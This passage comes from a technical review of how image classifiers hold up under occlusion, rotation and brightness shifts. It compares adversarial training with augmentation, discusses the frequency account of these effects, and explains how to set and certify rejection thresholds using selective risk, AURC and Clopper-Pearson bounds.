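*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found a similar pattern in newer models, using simulated snow and rain as scattered occluders and large bars, grids and blackouts as solid ones. It uses a single score to summarise how well accuracy holds up as the occlusion grows. The most accurate model listed, PE-Core-L, correctly classified 81% of uncovered vehicles. It scored 60% under snow, 62% under rain, and between 77% and 81% under the solid patterns. Each test ran only once, but the other models also did worse under snow and rain than under the solid patterns.

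### Pasted objects and real ones

OOD-CV is a benchmark that tests one kind of shift at a time, using ten classes of vehicles, furniture and similar objects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) added occlusion in *OOD-CV-v2*. They cut animals, plants and people out of photographs and pasted them over 40 to 60% of each target object and 20 to 40% of its surroundings. None of the occluders belongs to the ten classes, so naming one is never a correct answer or an excusable mistake.

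A ResNet-50 scored 83.9% on ordinary test images and 58.5% on the 5,779 covered ones. That 25.4-point drop was the largest caused by any of the six shifts in the benchmark. (The paper's text gives 15.4, which doesn't match its results.) The ranking of the shifts means little, however, because it depends on how much of the object Zhao and colleagues chose to hide. If they had hidden 10%, occlusion might have caused the smallest drop.

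On the same benchmark, occlusion seems to reduce accuracy more when it is combined with other shifts. Unusual poses alone lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 76.1%. If poses and occlusion each removed the same proportion of correct answers together as they do separately, accuracy under both would be about 53%, but it was 40.1%. Abbas and Deny found that a product rule worked well for combined rotations and changes of size, but here it would have overestimated accuracy.

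Pasted occluders may still be easier for classifiers than real ones. Kassaw and colleagues took their real examples from videos in which, for instance, one animal walks behind another. In the table above, Swin scores 69.8% under pasted objects and 59.4% under real occluders. The gap is also about 10 points when no more than half of the object is hidden. At that milder level, Swin scores 89.1% on uncovered objects, 88.2% under black boxes and 75.1% under real occluders, so a tester who used only black boxes would conclude that moderate occlusion is harmless.

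Some of this difference could have other causes. The objects covered by real occluders appear in different photographs from the uncovered ones, and may also be smaller, blurrier or in more unusual poses. Each occlusion level also spans a broad range, so the real occluders may have hidden more on average than the artificial ones.

Artificial occluders can probably identify a much better network, but they are unreliable for choosing between similar ones and for predicting accuracy in use. Kassaw and colleagues concluded that artificial occluders are good enough for ranking networks, after ranking 14 combinations of network and training method under real occluders and five artificial kinds. The rankings agreed far more than they would by chance. But the statistical test only rules out random rankings, which is easy to do when the networks range from the old VGG-16 to Swin. One transformer, the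 original ViT, came eighth under real occluders that hid up to half of the object and last under every artificial kind.

### Comparisons with people

Even a perfect classifier would lose accuracy when most of an object is hidden, so human accuracy is a useful reference. Early results suggested a large gap between people and networks. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) pasted two to four objects over each of 500 vehicles, usually hiding 60 to 80% of the vehicle. People scored 93.3%, while three convolutional networks scored between 50.0% and 62.6%.

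The human accuracy figure overstates how well people did, because the researchers excluded 5,359 of about 24,700 usable answers. Participants typed whatever name they liked, and the excluded answers fitted none of the five vehicle classes or more than one. Counting them as errors would lower human accuracy to about 73%, but that would be too harsh, since the participants didn't know the five classes and the networks could choose only among them. The true gap between people and networks probably lies between the gaps these two methods give.

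Kassaw and colleagues gave people the list of classes and found a much smaller gap. Twenty people each labelled 200 photographs, and the researchers left out the two who did worst.

| | Uncovered | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |

There were only 184 photographs at each level, so a gap of 2.8 points is about five photographs and could be due to chance. People lost 14.7 points between the first and last columns and Swin lost 16.8. Most of Swin's loss may therefore be unavoidable, at least on these photographs. The researchers left out blurry and very small images, and including them might have widened the gap between people and networks.

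### When the label becomes doubtful

The people in this test were wrong about one in five objects that were more than half hidden. The recorded label can still be correct, because it comes from a video in which the object may be clearly visible a moment earlier, but the single frame does not show enough to confirm the label.

If $v$ is the visible part of a picture and $p(k\mid v)$ is the probability that the object belongs to class $k$ given what is visible, no classifier can expect to be right more often than

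$$\max_k\ p(k \mid v)$$

Suppose only a wheel is visible, and half the pictures with such a wheel show bicycles and half show motorbikes. The best possible accuracy on these pictures is then 50%. High confidence in "bicycle" is therefore a mistake even when the label is "bicycle", and a good rejection rule would withhold the answer.

How much of an image can be covered before its label stops being valid depends on the classes. A bus remains distinguishable from a car when most of it is hidden, but two models of car may differ only in the grille, so covering 5% of the picture could remove all the evidence. A fixed severity limit is therefore a poor way to decide which images still have a valid label. It would be better to show the covered pictures to people who haven't seen the originals, and to score the pictures they disagree on separately.

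The occluder can also make the label ambiguous. If a cat stands in front of the dog in a photograph labelled "dog", a classifier that answers "cat" has still correctly named an animal in the picture. Kassaw and colleagues marked the centre of the picture to show people which object to name, but a classifier's only cue in the photographs is that the object is near the middle. They also note that an object may be mostly hidden behind another of the same class. A classifier can then get the right answer from the object in front, which makes it look better at handling occlusion than it is.

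### Training with masks

The usual remedy is to hide parts of the training pictures. Cutout covers a square with grey, and random erasing fills a rectangle with noise. CutMix replaces a rectangle with a piece of another training picture and adjusts the label in proportion to the areas. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) explains that a network may learn to recognise cats only by their faces, and that hiding the face forces it to learn about the body too. The benefit often fails to appear in ordinary test scores, and the paper suggests this is because the test sets contain little occlusion.

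The evidence for these methods often comes from tests with blank masks. *CutMix* (2019) reports that Cutout and CutMix greatly improved accuracy when black filled either the centre of the picture or everything around it. *MixPro* (2023), which describes a later method of mixing pictures, also reports an improvement on pictures with blacked-out patches.

These gains do not reliably carry over to real occluders. Kassaw and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 with and without CutMix. With more than half of the object hidden, CutMix raised accuracy from 26.7% to 48.4% under striped boxes and from 51.0% to 54.5% under pasted objects. Under real occluders, it lowered the ResNeXt-50's accuracy from 49.6% to 48.0% and also slightly lowered Swin's. The researchers did not test Cutout or random erasing, so this result is not direct evidence about grey or noisy masks.

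Zhu and colleagues made a more direct comparison for a different remedy, a memory added to AlexNet that is meant to restore the network's usual internal response to an uncovered object. The memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on objects behind plain masks, but did not improve it when other objects were pasted over them.

Gijzen and colleagues' method, OASIC, makes training with grey masks useful against other occluders. It compares each picture with reference photographs of uncovered objects, marks the regions that look out of place and paints them grey. It also estimates how much of the picture is covered, then passes the greyed picture to a classifier trained with about that much grey. Averaged over all levels of occlusion, accuracy was 23.7 points higher than for a classifier trained on uncovered cars. Training directly on cars covered with vegetation gained only about 5 points,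 perhaps because that classifier still had to distinguish the leaves from the car.

OASIC depends on finding the occluder, which becomes harder as less of the car remains visible. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, it scored 96% when vegetation covered a fifth of the picture and 67% when it covered four fifths. For rubble, the score fell from 94% to 58%. The occluders were cut-outs pasted into the pictures, so the method still needs a test on cars behind real trees.

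### Recognising parts

Zhu and colleagues designed a part-based model to avoid the problem. It first detects parts such as wheels and licence plates, then checks whether their positions fit a particular vehicle. For example, a licence plate low in the picture counts as evidence for a bus. Missing parts contribute no evidence, but the visible ones can still be enough to identify the vehicle. The model scored 67.0% under heavy occlusion, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary network. To train it, the researchers needed pictures with labels for 113 kinds of part.

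CompositionalNet, a part-based model, had beaten ordinary networks on vehicles, but it lost this advantage when Kassaw and colleagues tested it on more varied pictures. With more than half of the object hidden by real occluders, its accuracy was 32.1%, the lowest of all the networks tested. It was also the least accurate on uncovered objects, at 66.7%, so it may struggle mainly with the variety of animals and scenes rather than with occlusion. Animals bend, and their parts are less regularly positioned than the wheels of a bus.

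### Random and chosen positions

In all the tests so far, the occluder's position does not depend on how the classifier responds. This includes the foreground removal by Naseer and colleagues, where DINO chose the same patches for every classifier. In an adversarial test, the tester searches for the position that makes a particular classifier fail. If a classifier recognises dogs only by their noses, a small mask at a random position will rarely affect it, but a mask over the nose will always make it fail. It could have an average-case accuracy of 95% and a worst-case accuracy near zero.

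Searching for the worst position is easy for a plain mask of fixed size. A 34-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel picture at 191 positions in each direction, or 36,481 in total. Moving it in steps of 16 pixels leaves 144 positions, which is few enough to try, although the worst position may lie between two steps.

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this uniform occlusion, where every covered pixel has the same value, from non-uniform occlusion, where each can have its own. With non-uniform occlusion, an attacker can choose the contents of the patch as well as its position. A 34-by-34-pixel colour patch has 3,468 values, too many to try every combination, so attackers follow the gradient as they do for other adversarial perturbations. Such a patch can cause a misclassification without covering the object, because its pattern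 supplies strong false evidence for another class. A classifier that fails against it may still perform well when an ordinary obstruction, such as a lamp post, covers part of the object.

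## How the three shifts differ from adversarial perturbations

A lamp post can cover as many pixels as an adversarial patch, but only the patch is designed to fool a classifier. Rotation and brightness change also occur without an attacker, so training against adversarial perturbations may not prepare a classifier for tilted, dimly lit or partly hidden objects.

### Four points of comparison

The table compares an adversarial perturbation of a colour picture 224 pixels wide with the simplest form of each shift. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

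| | Adversarial perturbation | Rotation | Brightness offset | Plain square mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the classifier | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest change to a pixel | Often 8/255, about 0.03 | Up to 1 | The offset, such as 0.1 | Up to 1 |
| Values to choose | 150,528 | 1 | 1 | 2 for a fixed size |
| Usual search for the worst case | Follow the gradient | Try a grid of angles | Try a grid of offsets | Try a grid of positions |

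Laugros and colleagues measured how much an adversarial perturbation depends on the network it targets by attacking a ResNet-18 with projected gradient descent. Perturbations computed from the ResNet-18's own gradients reduced its robustness ratio to 0.00, so almost every answer was wrong. Perturbations computed on a different network, a VGG, left the ratio at 0.73. Networks evidently share some weaknesses, but most of the damage came from fitting the perturbation to the ResNet-18. A 20-degree rotation isn't fitted to any network, so it produces the same image whichever network is tested.

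A brightness change shows how poorly pixel distance matches what people see. Adding 0.1 to every pixel turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.6, and a person sees a slightly lighter photograph. This change is 3.2 times the common bound of 8/255, so a classifier trained within that bound has no guarantee against it. The perturbations that made the ResNet-18 fail were smaller, with strengths from 0.005 to 0.05 on the same scale.

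The $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, gives a similar result. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports that the brightness changes in CIFAR-10-C have an average norm of 2.26 at the mildest severity and 12.95 at the strongest. Even the mildest brightness change is therefore larger, on average, than any perturbation within the 8/255 bound.

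A larger pixel distance doesn't always make a picture harder to classify. At the strongest severity, brightness change has a larger norm than fog (12.95 against 10.20), but a standard network classified 93.3% of images correctly under brightness change and 88.5% under fog, averaged over all severities. For elastic distortion, the norm falls from 7.37 to 4.76 as the severity rises. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS, a distance computed from a trained network's internal features, usually follows the error rate more closely. The LPIPS distance is 0.13 for the strongest brightness change and 0.33 for the strongest fog.

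The number of values a tester must choose determines how they can search for the worst case. A rotation is set by its angle alone, so Engstrom and colleagues could try a whole grid of angles, which also avoided the local maxima of the loss where a gradient search gets stuck. Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, found similarly uneven losses for other transformations, including gamma correction and changes of perspective. They tried 50 random settings of each transformation on each picture and kept the most damaging one.

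Gradient searches work much better for pixel perturbations, but they can still miss the worst one and make a classifier look more robust than it is. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) therefore tests classifiers with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

### Adversarial in method, natural in content

Searching for the rotation angle at which a classifier performs worst is an attacker's method, because the result depends on the classifier's outputs. But the image it finds is still an ordinary rotated photograph, so the method used to choose an image doesn't determine what kind of image it is.

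| | Chosen without regard to the classifier | Searched for |
|---|---|---|
| Could occur in ordinary use | A random angle, a dim room, a lamp post | The worst angle, offset or mask position |
| Artificial | A fixed wave pattern | An adversarial perturbation |

The wave pattern comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, by Yin and colleagues. They added strong, regular stripes to ImageNet photographs and reduced accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. The same stripes cause errors on many photographs, and an attacker can apply them without using gradients.

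An ordinary camera can easily produce the angles that a search finds. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the standard classifier misclassified 75.3% of the pictures at one or more of the 31 angles, and 24.6% at a random angle. The pictures with at least one error were therefore misclassified at about a third of the angles on average (24.6/75.3), though they include pictures that the classifier also got wrong upright. Someone who photographs an object from this group a few times at different tilts will probably get at least one wrong answer, whereas random noise almost never reproduces an adversarial perturbation.

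Searching for the worst setting also greatly lowers accuracy under many other natural changes. A ResNet-50 that Sehwag and colleagues trained without augmentation scored 68.4% on unaltered ImageNet photographs. When they searched for the worst setting of each of 24 transformations, including rotation, brightness change and masking, its accuracy averaged 21.4%. This drop is a fair estimate of the risk if someone can choose the conditions, but it greatly overstates how often the network would fail under random ones.

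### Rotation after adversarial training

Engstrom and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with the same rotations they used on their standard classifiers. The last two columns show accuracy under rotation divided by accuracy on upright images.

| Images and training | Upright | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles | Ratio, random | Ratio, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
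| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.21% | 62.85% | 20.98% | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 95.68% | 70.98% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.65% | 95.27% | 72.03% | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 12.4 percentage points on upright pictures and 12.5 points at random angles. The ratios barely changed, so the classifier's tolerance of rotation stayed about the same while its general accuracy fell. On MNIST, neither measure changed much.

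When the digits were moved instead, the adversarially trained MNIST classifier did much worse than the standard one. Under the worst shift of up to 3 pixels, it scored 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for the standard classifier. With rotation and shifts combined, the scores were 1.20% and 26.02%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier scored slightly higher under the combination, at 6.02% against 2.80%, but neither would be usable.

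Engstrom and colleagues concluded that robustness to pixel perturbations is largely unrelated to robustness to rotations and shifts in position. When they applied both kinds of change to the same pictures, the losses of accuracy roughly added up. If both had mainly caused errors on the same pictures, the second would have caused little extra loss.

### What the equal averages hide

In a broader comparison on photographs, Laugros and colleagues trained four ResNet-18 networks against different adversarial attacks and tested them on the ten common changes in their benchmark. The table gives the robustness ratios of the standard network and the one trained against projected gradient descent.

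| Change | Standard | Adversarially trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Interference pattern | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Brightness change | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
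| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The individual results contradict their conclusion, drawn from the equal means, that adversarial robustness and robustness to common changes are independent. If the two were independent, adversarial training would leave each ratio roughly unchanged, but it raised the ratios for noise and blur considerably and lowered those for brightness and contrast. The other three adversarially trained networks show the same pattern, with ratios rising by at least 0.10 for noise and blur and falling by 0.06 to 0.08 for brightness.

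The means are equal only because of which changes the benchmark includes. Laugros and colleagues kept one noise and one blur, whereas ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs. If we count their noise result three times and their blur result four times, the standard network's mean becomes 0.83 and the adversarially trained network's 0.88. Adversarial training would then seem to help.

Independence holds better in the other direction, since training on tilted, dim and partly covered pictures evidently gives almost no protection against an attacker who can change individual pixels. A network that Laugros and colleagues trained on all ten common changes had a ratio of 0.01 under projected gradient descent, compared with 0.00 for the standard network. A ResNet-18 that Sehwag and colleagues trained on their 24 transformations scored 0% against pixel perturbations of up to 2/255.

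Of the three shifts, brightness provides the strongest evidence against adversarial training. The drop for rotation is small, although it occurred in all four networks. The occlusion test is weak evidence either way, because the masks were so small that the standard network kept 95% of its accuracy, which left almost no room for improvement. Laugros and colleagues do not report the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures. If adversarial training lowered that accuracy, as it did in the CIFAR-10 test, the ratios overstate how well these networks did under all three shifts.

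### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern of gains and losses by treating a picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and form its broad areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and form fine detail, such as fur. Adding the same amount to every pixel is the lowest-frequency change possible, because it alters only the picture's average pixel value.

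Their first step was to find which frequencies each corruption changes. They subtracted the original picture $X$ from the damaged one $C(X)$ and filtered the difference to keep only its high frequencies, an operation written $H$. The high-frequency share of the damage is

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

Natural photographs have most of their content in the low frequencies, while noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so noise mainly damages fine detail. Many kinds of blur also mainly affect fine detail. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

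Yin and colleagues then measured how sensitive the networks are to different frequencies by adding waves of equal strength, one at a time, to CIFAR-10 pictures. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the lowest ones. When they added random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

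Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This is probably because attacks on a standard network contain much more fine detail than natural photographs do, so a network trained on these attacks learns to ignore that detail. Attacks computed against the trained network then shift towards lower frequencies. Relying more on broad patterns should help when a corruption damages fine detail and hurt when it alters the broad patterns.

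To test this without any adversarial training, they put a filter that removes fine detail in front of an ordinary network. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.5% under one kind of noise and from 84.6% to 90.6% under defocus blur. It fell from 90.0% to 81.9% under fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under loss of contrast. Since the filter alone reproduced the pattern, the change in reliance could well cause it.

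One experiment contradicts a simple version of this account. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If only frequency mattered, this training should have improved the network's accuracy in real fog, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest. It fell even though the network had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves.

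Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because broad patterns contain most of the information in natural pictures. Another possible reason is that fog noise matches fog in the strength of each wave but not in how the waves fit together. Fog forms a connected veil that lightens the picture, while the noise brightens some areas and darkens others at random. Either way, the account is more reliable for damage to fine detail than for fog or brightness change. It makes no clear prediction for rotation or occlusion, neither of which is in CIFAR-10-C.

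### The conflict over brightness

Since a brightness offset has the lowest possible frequency, the account predicts that adversarial training should make a network more sensitive to it. Laugros and colleagues' result fits this prediction, but the CIFAR-10-C results of Yin and colleagues don't. Brightness change lowered their adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 87.25% to 87.05%. (This network is classifier B in the earlier comparison of measures, and their standard network is classifier A.)

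The table compares robustness ratios from three studies. Kireev and colleagues' ratios are for a network trained with a very small $\ell_2$ bound of 0.1.

| Study | Training | Brightness | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laugros and colleagues | Standard | 0.94 | 0.87 | not tested |
| | Adversarial | 0.87 | 0.75 | not tested |
| Yin and colleagues | Standard | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| | Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
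| Kireev and colleagues | Standard | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| | Adversarial | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Fog is harder for adversarially trained networks in both studies that include it. For changes in contrast, two studies found a large loss and the third found a slight gain. Only Laugros and colleagues found a loss for changes in brightness.

Yin and colleagues present their results in a way that makes the frequency account look stronger than these ratios do. They plot the difference in accuracy between each network and the standard network under each corruption. Their adversarially trained network was already 9 points behind the standard network on unaltered pictures. It was 8 points behind under brightness change and 5 behind under contrast loss, so its lower general accuracy accounts for both gaps. Only under fog, where it was 17 points behind, was the gap much larger than on unaltered pictures.

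The brightness changes in CIFAR-10-C may also have been too mild to show an effect. The standard networks lost only 1 or 2% of their accuracy under these changes, whereas Laugros and colleagues' standard networks lost 6% under theirs. The studies also used images of different sizes and different adversarial training, so we can't tell which difference matters. Testing the same two networks on a series of increasing brightness offsets would help separate these explanations.

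Under brightness change, the adversarially trained networks of both Yin and Kireev had lower absolute accuracy than the standard ones. Based on these results, an engineer who cares only about accuracy in bright or dim light has no reason to choose adversarial training.

### Adversarial training with a smaller bound

Kireev and colleagues make the best case for adversarial training. They argue that earlier studies trained networks with bounds that were too large, such as 8/255. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over 15 corruptions, a standard ResNet-18 scored about 75%. Adversarial training with a bound of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, but a bound of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%. A larger bound makes the network less accurate on unaltered images, and beyond a certain point this loss outweighs the gain in robustness.

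They also trained networks with a range of $\ell_2$ bounds. The table shows accuracy under some of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Standard | Bound 0.1 | Bound 0.5 | Bound 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
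| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

None of the eight bounds tried improved accuracy under brightness change, fog or contrast loss. The higher average comes from other corruptions, mainly noise, blur and compression. The best bound was chosen by its results on the test corruptions, which could have made the method look better than it is, but choosing it on four separate corruptions led to the same bound on CIFAR-10.

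Training within a distance of 0.1 also helps against much larger noise, with a length of about 5. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the nearest errors further away also moves the average ones further away. To see how this could work, suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near a picture. A change of length 0.1 aimed straight at the boundary brings the picture 0.1 closer to it. A change in a random direction brings the picture closer by only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1/55, of its length. Random noise would therefore need a length of about 5.5 to have the same effect, which is about the length of the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

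This argument applies to noise but not to the three shifts. A brightness offset moves all 3,072 values in the same direction, and how a rotation changes them depends on the object's outline. Neither change is in a random direction, so we have no reason to expect the same benefit.

The gain also almost disappears on larger photographs. On images from 100 ImageNet classes with the ImageNet-C corruptions, standard training scored 47.5% and the best ordinary adversarial training scored 48.4%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that the usual adversarial training can greatly reduce robustness on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and contrast loss. The two results are compatible because that paper tested existing networks without reducing the bound.

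Two other methods of adversarial training didn't remove the loss under brightness change either. AdvProp, which keeps separate internal statistics for normal and attacked pictures, scored 92.8% on brightened CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 92.0% for the bound of 0.1 and 93.3% for the standard network. A method by Kireev and colleagues that perturbs the network's internal features as well as the pixels scored 91.5%.

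AugMix, which augments images without any attack, scored 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C overall, more than adversarial training with any of the bounds. Adding Kireev and colleagues' method to AugMix raised the score to 88.5%, so adversarial training may be more useful as an addition to augmentation than as a replacement for it.

### Attacks on shifted pictures

A tester can also combine the two kinds of change by attacking images that have already been shifted. An adversarially trained classifier might resist perturbations on normal photographs but not on foggy ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *OODRobustBench* with 23 shifts between data sets and six kinds of attack that were not used in training.

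A study of 706 models found an almost perfectly linear relation between robustness to attack on ordinary pictures and on shifted ones. Earlier evidence for such a relation came from only 39 models and three shifts. A developer can therefore use the ordinary attack test to predict roughly how well a classifier resists attacks after a shift, although resistance tends to be much lower on shifted pictures. We can't infer from this relation whether adversarial training improves accuracy on unattacked shifted pictures.

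*OODRobustBench* also identifies ways to improve resistance to attack after a shift, including extra training data, augmentation and newer network designs. More recent work still treats resistance to attack and accuracy under shift as separate properties. For example, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to changes in background or style.

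A single network can be robust to both pixel attacks and transformations if it is trained on both. When Sehwag and colleagues added pixel perturbations to the 24 transformations in their training mix, accuracy against pixel attacks rose from 0% to 64%, while robustness to the transformations fell by only 1 to 5%.

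## Setting a rejection threshold and testing it on shifted images

Training on transformed images reduces errors under rotation, brightness change and occlusion but doesn't remove them, so a classifier also needs a way to withhold doubtful answers. To test a rejection rule, the tester picks a confidence score, sets a threshold using ordinary images, and then applies the same threshold to shifted images.

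### Two confidence scores

The most common score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer:

$$s(x)=\max_k\, p_k(x)$$

The main alternative is the entropy of all the class probabilities:

$$H(x)=-\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln p_k(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, so an entropy rule accepts images with entropy below the threshold. The toy classifier of dogs, cats and horses gave the upright dog a maximum probability of 0.94, with an entropy of 0.27. When it classified a rotated dog as a cat with a probability of 0.51, the entropy was 1.02, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10.

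Maximum probability and entropy can rank images differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but the first set has an entropy of 0.69 and the second has an entropy of 1.04. In practice the difference is often negligible. Gogulapati found that the two scores rank the CIFAR-10 test images in almost exactly the same order.

More elaborate confidence scores are not necessarily better. Gogulapati also measured how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of the predicted class, and compared scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC was 0.923 for entropy, 0.822 for distance, and 0.881 for a combination of distance, entropy and maximum probability. The 5,000 most trusted answers included 8 errors under entropy and 34 under the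 combination. These results come from a single training run on unshifted images, so distance could still be useful under shift.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, compared the maximum probability with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs each image through the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. The two scores did equally well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, when each rule accepted 60% of the images, the error rate on those images was 10% with the maximum probability and more than 20% with dropout. The maximum probability needs no extra computation, so it is a sensible default and a baseline for any other score.

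### Coverage and selective risk

For $n$ test images, let $s_i$ be the confidence score of image $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With a threshold $\tau$, coverage $C$ and selective risk $R$ are

$$C(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau],\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i} e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}$$

If the rule rejects every image, the risk is zero divided by zero. Software that replaces this with zero would make a useless rule look perfect. Gogulapati leaves the risk undefined in this case, and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) sets it to infinity.

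Raising the threshold usually lowers the risk but can also increase it. Suppose a rule accepts ten answers and the only wrong one has the highest confidence. As the threshold rises, the rule rejects the right answers until only the wrong one is left, and the risk climbs from 10% to 100%.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Researchers often want to compare scores without committing to a threshold. They sort the images from most to least confident and compute $R_k$, the error rate among the top $k$, for every $k$. Plotting these values against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and averaging them gives the area under it:

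$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}R_k$$

Lower values are better. In Gogulapati's test, the AURC was 0.0086 for entropy and 0.0185 for distance.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. With 1,000 images, an error on the most confident image adds about 0.0075 to the AURC, while an error on the 500th adds about 0.0007. The first error counts about eleven times as much, even though any threshold that accepts at least half the images accepts both.

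As a result, the worse of two methods can get the better AURC. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with the better AURC was less accurate and worse at ranking errors below correct answers. The other method made 446 errors, but four very confident ones raised its curve sharply at low coverage. Most images with such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the AURC may partly measure mistakes in the labels.

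Traub and colleagues propose averaging a different quantity, the generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images, including rejected ones. An error on the most confident of 1,000 images then counts only twice as much as an error on the 500th. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the resulting area is

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

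With Gogulapati's accuracy of 92.92% and an AUROC of 0.923 for entropy, the AUGRC is about 0.0076, which means that about 0.76% of the images would produce an accepted wrong answer, averaged over all thresholds. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of the six data sets that Traub and colleagues examined.

Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, which limits their use in a shift test. If a shift raises the confidence on every image without changing the order, the areas stay the same, but a rule with a fixed threshold accepts more answers, including more wrong ones. The areas are useful for choosing a score, but to find out what a rule does on shifted images, the tester has to fix its threshold.

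### Choosing the threshold

The tester sets the threshold on calibration images, which are labelled, unshifted images used in neither training nor the final test. The error rate among the accepted calibration images is an estimate, and with few images it can be far too low by chance, so the tester uses a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate to account for this.

Suppose the rule accepts $m$ calibration images and $k$ of those answers are wrong. The bound is the risk $b$ that solves

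$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true risk is $b$. With $\delta=0.05$, if the true risk were above $b$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors would be less than 5%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the risk is at most $b$.

With no errors, the equation becomes $(1-b)^m=\delta$. To certify a risk of at most 5% with $\delta=0.05$, the tester needs $0.95^m\le 0.05$, and the smallest such $m$ is 59. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, the tester needs 93 accepted images, and if two are wrong, 124. To certify a risk of at most 1%, the tester needs 299 accepted images even with no errors. These totals include only accepted images, so if the rule rejects half the images, the tester needs about twice as many calibration images.

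The figure of 59 also assumes the tester chose one threshold before looking at the calibration labels. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and a tester who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best-looking one is more likely to pick such a bound. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried.

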